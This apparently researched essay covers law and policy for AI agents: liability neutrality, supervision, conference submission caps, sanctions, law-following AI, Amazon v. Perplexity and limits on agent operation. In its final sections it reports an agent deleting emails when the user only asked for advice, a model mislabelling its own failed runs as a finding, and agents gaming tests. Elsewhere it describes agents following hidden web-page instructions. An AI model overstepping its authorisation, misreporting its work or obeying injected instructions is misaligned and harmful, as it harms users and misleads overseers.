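Abbott argues that the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. He thinks current law discriminates in both directions. It may keep a driverless car off the road even if the car is much safer than a human driver, while tax rules often favour machines. In the BRINK interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, he gives the example of a restaurant that replaces a cashier with a robot. The restaurant no longer owes payroll tax on the job, so it may automate even where a person would be more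 efficient.

Abbott supports equal rules because they benefit people, not because machines deserve fair treatment. In his view, AI has no humanlike consciousness or interests and no moral claim to rights. He treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons, and he does not want it to come at the expense of transparency or accountability. In practice, the principle means that anyone who wants different limits for people and machines has to justify them.

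Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, works the idea out for accident law:

1. A central aim of accident law is to reduce accidents.
2. Businesses consider the cost of liability when they choose between a person and a machine.
3. If a person causes an accident, the victim must usually prove negligence, meaning that a reasonable person would have acted differently. If a machine causes the same accident, its supplier is usually strictly liable, so the victim need only prove a defect, however careful the supplier was.
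4. Machines therefore carry a higher liability cost than people, which discourages businesses from using them even where they are safer.
5. Where a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a person on average, courts should therefore judge the machine's act by the standard of negligence.

Abbott compares three accidents on a building site. In the first, a crane operator misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, the crane tips over in normal use. In the third, a computer controls the crane and drops the frame after misjudging the location. Courts now treat the third accident like the second, as the result of a defective product. Abbott thinks it has more in common with the first, because the computer has taken over the operator's job and made the same mistake.

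Strict liability does give manufacturers a stronger incentive to improve their machines. Abbott answers that replacing people with machines may save more lives than improving the machines further. In his example, a person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles. The person causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer is ten times safer, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer another ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the person with a second computer like the original would reduce it to 20.

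The fourth step holds only for some machines. If a delivery firm's drivers cause 100 crashes a year, 60 of them through negligence, the firm pays for 60. A machine that caused 80 crashes would be safer than the drivers, but under strict liability its supplier might have to pay for all 80. A machine that caused 20 would cost less than the drivers under either rule. Waymo's taxis resemble the second machine, judging by their injury crashes. Strict liability is therefore most likely to hold back machines that are only slightly safer than people, and suppliers of those machines would find it hardest to prove in court that they are safe.

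The change would also deny compensation to people hurt in accidents that no reasonable driver could have avoided. *Liability for Robots* suggests a compromise called "manufacturer residual liability", in which operators and potential victims are liable for their own negligence and the manufacturer pays for accidents that are nobody's fault. This would preserve the manufacturer's incentive to develop safer robots.

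Neutrality could eventually make the rules stricter for people. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done. A driver who hit a child that a self-driving car would have avoided would be liable, even if no human could have braked in time. People could still drive, but they would bear the financial risk.

### Watching the people too

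David Hardoon, a former chief data officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, makes a similar complaint about supervision in *The ‘human exception’ in AI governance* (2026). He argues that regulators scrutinise algorithms closely but trust the people who work beside them. In call centres, AI voice agents need full transcripts, constant checks for changes in behaviour and a kill switch, while managers mostly rely on periodic samples and a supervisor's judgement for human operators taking the same calls.

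A supervisor who reviews only a sample of calls can miss most mistakes. If an operator mishandles eight of 800 calls in a month and the supervisor listens to five, the supervisor has about a 5% chance of hearing even one of the mishandled calls. Software that checks transcripts for an AI agent's mistakes could also check the operator's.

Hardoon wants "entity agnostic" governance, which would judge people, AI and mixed teams by the same measurable properties. For employees, this could mean fatigue monitoring (like the drowsiness alerts in cars), bias audits and limits on their authority. He offers no figures to show that people are the weak point in such systems, though this gets some support from evidence that most judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

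Identical monitoring still burdens people more than software. Constant surveillance takes away an employee's privacy and probably some dignity, while a program loses nothing when its owner records everything it does. Hardoon acknowledges that some people would find the measures invasive and dehumanising. Employees are also subject to controls that don't apply to software, such as professional norms and the risk of dismissal, so comparing only transcripts and kill switches understates how closely people are governed. A company can avoid most of these difficulties by limiting what either may do. For example, a $200 cap on refunds without a second approval protects it equally well from a tired operator and a faulty voice agent.

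### Automation as a proxy

Abbott and Hardoon can both accept that machines are riskier than people in some systems. Their arguments imply that rules for those systems should target the risk itself where possible, rather than automation.

An online service has 1,000 automated accounts and 9,000 human ones. 200 of the automated accounts and 90 of the human accounts flood the service with requests. The operator can ban automation or cap each account's volume.

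| | Flooding accounts stopped | Flooding accounts missed | Harmless accounts hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automation | 200 | 90 | 800 |
| Volume cap, accurate measurement | 290 | 0 | 0 |
| Volume cap that misses 20% of flooding accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 232 | 58 | 97 |

Automated accounts are 20 times as likely as human accounts to flood the service, but four in five banned accounts are harmless. Even the inaccurate cap does better than the ban on every measure.

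The ban is defensible if the operator can't measure request volume in time to act. The PmWiki site was in roughly this position when scrapers spread their requests over thousands of addresses. A flood that takes down the service in two seconds would also be too fast to measure.

The link between automation and harm must also be strong, and it can be weak even if automated accounts are much more likely than human ones to cause harm. If 900 of the 1,000 automated accounts flooded the service, banning them all would shut out only 100 harmless ones. If 200 did, the operator would need to be sure that stopping each flooding account was worth shutting out four harmless ones.

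The harm from wrongful bans also depends on how easily owners can get them reversed. If the owner of a harmless program can get an exemption within an hour, the 800 wrongful bans are a nuisance, but if each owner has to hire a lawyer and wait six months, most will give up. However, an appeals process does nothing about the 90 human accounts that the ban misses.

A proxy can also become less reliable once a rule depends on it. If half of the 200 flooding programs start to pose as people, the ban stops only 100 of them and still blocks the 800 whose owners were honest.

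### Capping papers instead of banning AI

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, recently had to choose between these kinds of rule. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems or why they matter. The organisers of the 2027 conference let authors and reviewers use language models if they disclosed it, and limited each author to five submissions.

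STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the volume of submissions as one reason for the policies. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, but submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just risen by 50% and 66%. The committee thought it could reasonably expect 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more if it did nothing to limit the growth.

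After the deadline on 2 November 2026, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as the year before and more than the top of that range. The cap did not keep the total near its old level, though there might have been even more papers without it. A limit per author does not restrict the number of authors, so 900 people who would otherwise not have submitted could double the number of submissions by sending one paper each, without any of them coming near the cap. The number of papers under review may since have fallen, because under STOC's *Author Video Instructions* any paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn.

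The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must appear on screen to explain the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. This neutral rule addresses the committee's other worry, that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, more directly than the cap does. It catches an author who doesn't understand a proof, whether a model or a co-author wrote it.

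Both rules can hurt people who did nothing wrong. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that the cap may harm students with an active adviser, because an adviser who already has five submissions can't co-author another with a student. The post also warns that judging papers by their videos would disadvantage non-native English speakers. According to STOC's call for papers, authors can ask the committee chair for an exception to any of the policies.

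The machine learning conference ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) combined a neutral cap with a proxy. Nobody may appear on more than 20 submissions for 2027, a limit that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded in 2026. Authors may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. The organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among the authors.

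This proxy identifies weak papers reasonably well, but ICLR acknowledges many papers in the group were excellent. It limits the harm by allowing one paper instead of none. It also expects some authors to try to evade the rule by offering a qualified reviewer credit for work the reviewer did not do, just as some bot operators disguise their bots. According to STOC's explanation, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 for 2026, so these limits did not prevent rapid growth either.

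Other institutions have chosen caps that apply to everyone. Gault (2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting submissions after they doubled in two years and its moderators could no longer keep up. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes the limit as a cap on individual submissions. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) recommends a proposal by a group of theory faculty for hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. This limit may reduce volume more than a conference's cap, because it removes part of the reward for writing a fourth paper.

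### Punishing a machine

A conference can enforce its cap by refusing the sixth paper, whoever wrote it. But many laws work by threatening to punish people afterwards, and the case for equal rules is weakest for these laws. A person who commits fraud risks disgrace, a fine and prison, while an AI agent has no reputation among friends to lose, usually owns nothing, and can't go to prison.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers what could replace these penalties. Authorities could disable or deregister an agent, bar it from certain activities, confiscate any assets it controls, or alter or destroy it. Kolt sees three obstacles. Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them money. Disabling an agent may become impossible in practice if its abilities exceed those of humans. Even sanctions that authorities can enforce may not deter an agent whose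 motives differ from those of people and companies.

Kolt therefore turns from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes to the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Holmes advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. Hart observed that in a working legal system many people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, even when nobody is watching. An agent with this attitude would obey without any threat, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt says it is an open question whether researchers can build such an agent. They already struggle to make agents follow users' instructions reliably, and agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a test but not its aim.

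### A duty to refuse illegal acts

If punishing an offence afterwards is unreliable, the agent's designers can try to prevent it. Cullen O'Keefe's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) defends "law-following AI", the proposal that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their principals want them to.

A duty to refuse illegal actions would hold agents to a stricter standard than people. A courier with urgent medicine can park illegally and accept a $60 fine. People have also broken unjust laws openly and gone to prison for it, and some of those laws changed as a result. An agent with this duty could do neither. Kolt warns that if AI enforced every law perfectly, it could end civil disobedience and make bad laws harder to reform. Agents that always refused could have a milder version of the same effect in work that people had largely handed over to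 them.

The stricter standard for agents has a good justification, though. A courier who parks illegally chooses to break the law and pays the fine, whereas an agent that does so leaves someone else to pay. The agent's principal can still break the law in person and face the penalty. Copies of an agent are also likely to make the same choice. One courier who decides to ignore a parking rule blocks a street for five minutes, but the same decision by a model used in 50,000 delivery vans would make the rule ineffective.

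The duty is hard to define because laws generally bind persons, and AI agents are not legal persons. O'Keefe considers two solutions. Under what he calls the fictive approach, an agent breaks the law if a human doing the same thing would break it. This requires no new legal category, but it is hard to apply when an agent copies itself or deals with hundreds of people at once, which no human can do.

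The fictive approach also doesn't work for limits that apply only to automated agents. India bans algorithms from placing market orders, for example, but a person who placed the same order would have done nothing wrong. O'Keefe makes this point about AI-specific laws in general. He prefers the actual approach, in which the law imposes real duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them any rights. Abbott likewise thinks that a legal status for AI could consist only of obligations, but warns that this status could encourage people to humanise AI and expect too much of it.

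Giving AI agents real legal duties would also make it easier to hold their principals liable. Under American law, an employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act only if the employee breached a duty. If AI agents have no duties, a court that wants to treat a principal like an employer has no breach to rely on, unless it adopts the legal fiction that the agent had a duty.

However, an agent that refuses every illegal act could still do a great deal of harm by exploiting loopholes. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that humans could not understand.

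### Which agent did it?

Whether the law punishes agents or their principals, someone first has to establish which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents, which use a network-mapping service run by other AIs. Three months later the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

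Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each action to a human principal, as banks do when they check who their customers are. "Thick" identification separates the agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the one that did wrong. People's bodies separate them automatically, but it is unclear whether the 18 versions of the AI assistant are one offender or 18, and deleting one might not affect the goals of the rest.

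Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. It could own money and computing power, make contracts and be sued, and its acts would count legally only if they carried its digital certificate. The certificate would provide thin identification. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to follow from self-interest, because agents that need the company's resources would share control only with agents that have the same goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. A fine would then reduce the resources the agents need, whether or not they care about the law.

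This is a prediction about how agents would behave in a market that does not exist yet. The proposal would also give AI agents control of property, which is dangerous if their goals are harmful. An agent that acts without a certificate would be as hard to trace as before. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and that the law would have to make A-corps compulsory in some settings. Thin identification is much simpler to implement. India's brokers already link every API order to an investor without deciding how many algorithms that investor has.

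### Whether liability for principals is enough

An agent's indifference to punishment might not matter if its acts could always be traced to a principal who had to pay for the damage. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch (2025) argues that existing accident law can deal with AI agents after some targeted changes. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. They could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch finds special difficulties mainly with very complex systems and with systems that largely benefit people other than those who are liable.

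Arbel and colleagues reply with the case of a shop employee who commits murder. The law sometimes holds the employer liable, for instance if it ignored warning signs, but it would be perverse if only the employer ever faced a penalty. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent the crime by choosing not to commit it, while the employer can't watch everyone all day. A principal is in a similar position with an AI agent. It may choose and instruct the agent carefully and still be unable to predict what the agent will do, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating.

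Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of AI each side has in mind. Herbosch limits his analysis to systems that perform specific tasks, and today's agents do much more varied work, which makes their mistakes harder to foresee. But strict liability makes a principal or developer pay even for harm they did not foresee, which gives them a reason to choose safer agents and restrict what those agents can do. Abbott's version of negligence would also make suppliers pay for many unforeseen acts, because the test is whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did, not whether the supplier could have predicted it.

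Liability works less well when the principal can't pay for the damage. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $50,000 a year. A safeguard that cuts the risk by 90% would prevent $45,000 of that and cost $20,000. A large company that would have to pay the full $50 million has good reason to buy it. A principal with $1 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only $900 a year, and the principal will probably take the risk.

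Reckless people without money pose the same problem, which is one reason many countries require drivers to carry insurance. The threat of prison also deters people who could never pay a fine, but it does not deter an AI agent. The agent's principal will rarely go to prison for an act he did not intend and could not have foreseen. Principals who live abroad or whom nobody can identify may escape both fines and prison.

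Compulsory insurance would close part of this gap. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would charge the small principal roughly $50,000 a year without the safeguard and $5,000 with it, so buying the safeguard would save money. The requirement could apply to anyone whose activity might cause more damage than they could pay for, whether or not they use AI. It would not reach principals who stay anonymous, and money is a poor remedy for deaths. Those cases give a reason for limits that apply before an agent acts, such as requiring it to identify its principal or capping what it can do. That reason does not apply equally to a person whom the police can find and a court can imprison.

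## AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf

Many AI agents work in the account of a logged-in customer, so the person they act for is easy to identify. The customer is allowed to use the website, but people disagree about whether that permission also covers software acting for the customer.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can compare products and buy them through the user's Amazon account. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion excerpted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

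Amazon's terms ban the use of robots and similar tools to extract data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using its agents on Amazon's site about a year before suing, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. In its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade it.

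Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping on a person's behalf. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that users' login details stay on their own devices and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

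Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986 that forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that Chesney thought Amazon likely to win because Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts with the customers' authorisation but without Amazon's. On this reading, an agent needs permission from both the user and the website's owner. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it.

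At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Tung said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. Perplexity instead compared Comet to Apple's browser, Safari, arguing that Apple does not access Amazon when someone visits Amazon with Safari (MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*).

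On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court distinguished an earlier case, in which a company called Power Ventures had accessed Facebook with its users' permission, because Comet's users reach Amazon through their own computers. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent, and it applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

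An agent that opened Amazon from its developer's servers might therefore be treated differently, even if it bought the same kettle for the same customer. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments under McCarthy's article that a developer who helps its users enough may cross an undefined line and legally become the one who acts. The computer's location matters for deciding who accessed the site, but it has little effect on how much load or risk the agent creates.

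### What Amazon can still do

The court interpreted only the CFAA and its California counterpart, and only on the record before it. It said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. If users are the ones accessing Amazon, they are also the ones breaking those terms, so Amazon could, for example, close their accounts. The ruling makes one kind of claim against Perplexity unlikely to succeed, but does not give anyone a right to shop through an agent.

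Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, this time relying on contract law. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August decision depended on how Comet works, so it could lose much of its force if Amazon proves that the court had the wrong facts.

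Amazon had begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not require Amazon to allow any of these agents on its site.

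### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, July 2026), published before the ruling, argues for something close to the right that the court did not create. It proposes three principles.

The first is delegation, meaning that a user who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent. The agent acts on the user's entitlement, much as a relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a browser, which a website shouldn't choose for its visitors.

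A website may forbid a subscriber to lend a password to a friend. The paper argues that this doesn't justify forbidding an agent, because the friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas the agent was never a potential customer. This is right about the agent but leaves out its developer, who may earn fees from the user or learn from the pages the agent sees. The paper deals with part of this by limiting the agent to what the user has authorised. An agent that also collected training data for its developer would exceed that authority and lose its claim to access.

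The second principle is transparency. Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and whoever they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, the agent may show that someone has authorised it without naming that person. Agents would still have a reason to hide their identity if platforms could block them at will.

Proportional restriction, the third principle, allows platforms to limit agents only in response to concrete risks. Evidence of a risk can come from past incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. A restriction must then pass three tests, which Pattison and colleagues take from constitutional law:

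1. It is suited to achieving its aim.
2. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. Its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose a shop bans all agents because they overload its servers. The ban passes the first test because it reduces the load, but it fails the second if a cap on page requests would work as well. A rule that customers must confirm any purchase above $500 themselves is more likely to pass all three, because confirming takes a few seconds and could prevent an expensive mistake.

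Under these principles, Amazon had good reason to demand that Comet identify itself. If Comet had done so, Amazon would have needed evidence of a specific risk to block it. Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon had submitted no evidence of harm to Amazon's reputation, even though the assistant had operated for eight months. That argument was about the injunction, but under the third principle it would also be relevant to the block itself.

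### Whether an agent does only what its user could do

The delegation principle is easiest to accept when an agent only saves its user the trouble of clicking. Pattison and colleagues concede that agents can do things no person could, but reply that developers can confine agents to tasks that their users are "able and entitled to perform". People are entitled to do many things that they aren't able to do in practice. Anyone may open 3,000 hotel pages, but this would take a person 25 hours at 30 seconds a page, while an agent could do it in about an hour.

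Limiting agents to what their users could do by hand would remove much of their value. The paper itself lists comparing prices and monitoring opportunities among their benefits, and both are useful largely because people lack the time to do them. But if agents may keep working longer than a person could, permission to visit a website covers far more activity than the site's owner expected when granting it.

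Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. This is a remark, not a measurement, but it shows how quickly load could grow. If a share s of users switched to such agents and the number of tasks stayed the same, total traffic would be this multiple of the old level:

1 + 19s

If 10% of users switched to agents, traffic would rise to 2.9 times its old level. It would grow further if people gave agents tasks they wouldn't have bothered to do themselves.

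An agent's persistence can also cost a business money without straining its servers. Suppose a shop refunds the difference when a customer finds a lower price elsewhere, and the average refund is $20. If customers claim on 2% of 100,000 orders, the shop pays $40,000. If agents check every order and claim on 80%, it pays $1.6 million. Every customer was entitled to the refund, so the shop has no good reason to treat the claims as abuse. It can make the offer less generous, but people who shop without an agent would then get less too.

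Sometimes an agent's persistence harms other users directly. An agent might reserve tables at six restaurants for the same evening and cancel five of them an hour beforehand. A person could do this too, but few would make the effort. A booking site can prevent it by limiting each customer to one reservation per evening, whether the customer or an agent makes it.

Agents can take more actions on a website than their users could by hand. Websites can still let people delegate to agents if each person has one total limit that covers their own actions and those of all their agents.

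### The platforms' objections

Pattison and colleagues accept the objection about cost most readily, since server load is a legitimate ground for restriction. They add that most of the load from AI today comes from programs collecting training data, which their principles do not protect. On websites that use the internet company Cloudflare, traffic from these programs peaked in 2025 at 32 times the traffic from agents acting for users. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban shopping agents because of today's overload, but it will weaken as more people use them.

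Fraud is harder to deal with. An agent can mistake instructions hidden in a web page for its user's and send money or data to a criminal. The paper allows restrictions to prevent fraud and calls for agents to carry authenticated credentials. But credentials don't show whether an agent resists hidden instructions, and a platform can't easily test an agent that runs elsewhere. Requiring the platform to produce evidence of risk is therefore fair only if developers have to share their own test results.

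Privacy raises a similar problem, because an agent may send the contents of a page to another company. Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which would not happen if the user read the page without it. Users can accept this for their own purchases, but not for other people whose messages or addresses appear on the screen. Pattison and colleagues count third-party privacy as a legitimate ground for restriction. They are right, but this also means that an agent can differ from a browser in ways that matter to people other than its user.

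Amazon's biggest potential loss from agents may be advertising revenue. Its advertising business relies on sponsored products, according to The Decoder, and an agent can ignore them. Amazon disputes that advertising is its motive and has said that agents would cause a "degraded shopping experience", as FindLaw reports. It also complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. A worse shopping experience is a weak reason for a ban, because it affects customers who chose the agent and can stop using it.

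Pattison and colleagues reply that the law lets people block advertisements in their browsers, so lost advertising revenue should not justify blocking agents either. The comparison shows that users do nothing wrong by avoiding advertisements, but not that a website must serve those users, and some sites turn away visitors who use ad blockers.

The objection is also stronger for some websites than for others. Amazon still earns money from the sale when an agent ignores its advertisements, but a news site that earns $20 per 1,000 page views loses the full two cents from a visit if an agent reads the article and summarizes it for its user. The paper suggests that agents could make tiny payments for content, since they can judge whether an article is worth two cents without wasting their user's time. Until such payments are common, a news site has a better case than Amazon for restricting agents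 that do not pay.

Some online spaces exist for people to meet other people. If a member of a bereavement group sends an agent to offer condolences, the others may feel deceived even if it rarely posts. Pattison and colleagues allow such groups to exclude agents, but treat this as an exception that needs concrete justification. They also accept Wikipedia's block of TomWikiAssist. A small support group should probably not have to justify excluding agents at all, because its members can decide whom they want to talk to and outsiders lose almost nothing.

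Finally, platforms argue that they own their websites and may choose their business partners. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The paper points out that the law has long protected screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people, although they too come between a website and its visitor. But a screen reader doesn't open hundreds of pages to choose a product, so the comparison is a better argument for giving agents access than for allowing them unlimited use.

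Ownership is a better argument for blocking agents when it comes from a small shop than from a company that could use it to protect its own agent. Amazon's "Buy For Me" tool lets customers buy from other brands within its app. If Amazon blocks rival agents while promoting its own, customers may end up with an assistant that serves Amazon's interests better than theirs. Pattison and colleagues rightly treat protecting one's own agent as an illegitimate motive, though outsiders will find it hard to distinguish from a sincere concern about security.

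### Blocking compared with graduated limits

Websites that block crawlers collecting training data often also block agents that act on a user's request. In November 2025 Amazon blocked "ChatGPT-User", which fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question, according to Modern Retail (2025). Amazon had already blocked OpenAI's crawler for training data.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites limit the rate of agents' requests instead of blocking agents entirely. Agents would attach a label to each request stating what they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do. Websites would publish their rules in a file called agents.txt, which would allow different levels of access for different purposes. It would replace robots.txt, the file in which sites now ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

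The proposed charges follow the same idea. An agent should owe what the person it represents would owe, so an agent running personal errands would not be charged as a commercial service. A free tier would have rate limits, and paid subscriptions would measure use in tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) instead of page views.

To compare these approaches, suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a day who open 15 pages each, or 15,000 pages in total. Then 100 of them start using agents that open 300 pages each.

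| Rule | Pages served per day | Effect on the 100 customers with agents |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 43,500 | Their agents compare everything |
| Block on agents | 13,500 to 15,000 | They shop by hand or go elsewhere |
| 60 pages per customer per day | 19,500 | Their agents compare fewer offers |
| 60 free pages, then 0.1 cents a page | 19,500 to 43,500 | They pay up to 24 cents for a full comparison |

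The cap, a neutral limit, removes more than four-fifths of the extra load without turning anyone away. The charge lets customers decide whether a longer search is worth paying for. An hourly cap would be less effective, because an agent could spread its 300 pages over the day, which would lower the peaks but leave the total unchanged.

Tiers based on an agent's purpose are less reliable than tiers based on volume. A company that tracks competitors' prices could claim that its agent was shopping for a person, and the shop couldn't tell the difference from the first 60 pages the agent visited. Volume caps work poorly where one visitor can pose as many visitors, as on the PmWiki site, but a shop can reserve the larger allowance for logged-in customers.

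Graduated limits also can't prevent harm from a single action, such as a fraudulent payment or a machine-written message in a bereavement group. A platform can require customers to confirm payments, but the bereavement group has no comparable safeguard short of blocking agents, so a block is reasonable there.

### Proposals to change the law

Users have little recourse under existing American law when a platform blocks their agents. Pattison and colleagues explain that competition law generally imposes no duty to help a rival, so a platform could defend a block as its choice of whom to deal with. They see more promise in the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive practices. If a platform sold subscriptions that appeared to offer full access but secretly slowed down customers' agents, the commission might treat the failure to disclose this as deceptive. This could force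 platforms to disclose that they block agents, but not to stop blocking them.

A right to use an agent would probably need new legislation. On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. Pattison and colleagues describe their proposals as very close to it. They also point to Warner's earlier ACCESS Act, which aims to let people move their data between platforms and to make competing services work together. A discussion draft has no legal force, so platforms can still set their own rules for agents, subject to existing law.

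## Setting operating limits for AI agents

A trading program or a crawler does one kind of job, so its owner can test it on that job. An AI agent may sort a mailbox and then book a hotel, and nobody can test it on everything its principal might ask for. The principal usually describes the task in ordinary language, which leaves gaps, and the agent may depart from even a clear instruction.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent sends her a list, but it has already deleted several promotional messages. She loses nothing important, but she had only asked for advice. Conventional access rights would have prevented this only if she had thought to withhold the right to delete.

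### How far the earlier grounds apply

Speed and volume justify caps on AI agents as much as on older programs, though an agent that drafts one contract a day doesn't need a speed limit. In the loss formula, an agent can increase the number of actions per minute and, if it works unattended, the number of minutes before someone stops it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name can coordinate more than a thousand other agents, so a cap should cover all of a principal's agents together.

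The risk that agents will behave alike is probably greater than with trading programs, because many unrelated firms run their agents on the same few models. A web page with hidden instructions that fools one copy of a model will probably fool others. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

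Unproven safety is also a good reason to limit agents, but their safety record has no common unit like the miles driven by driverless cars. A thousand hotel bookings without a mistake are little evidence of whether an agent will delete the wrong folder, so the limits need to depend on the task.

Requiring an agent to give reasons matters when it decides something about another person, such as whether to refund a customer. If a purchasing agent passes over a supplier's offer, the supplier is owed no more explanation than if a human buyer had done so. The principal still needs to know what the agent did. A log kept by separate software is better evidence of this than the agent's own account, because models' explanations often omit what led to their answers.

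The need to hold someone responsible for harm justifies limits on agents mainly when the principal could not pay for the harm or nobody can find the principal. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, with liability moving from the user to the developer as the user loses control. Developers would then have a reason to build good controls, because they would bear more of the liability when a user could not stop an agent.

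### Reliability in late 2026

The best agents can now complete a large minority of real freelance projects to a professional standard. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps, and human evaluators compare the results with work by paid professionals. At the index's release in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

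A limit based on last year's failure rate could already be out of date. But the index measures the quality of the work, not whether the agent followed its instructions. A client can't reject an email the agent has already sent, as they could a bad video.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusions would probably have missed the mistake.

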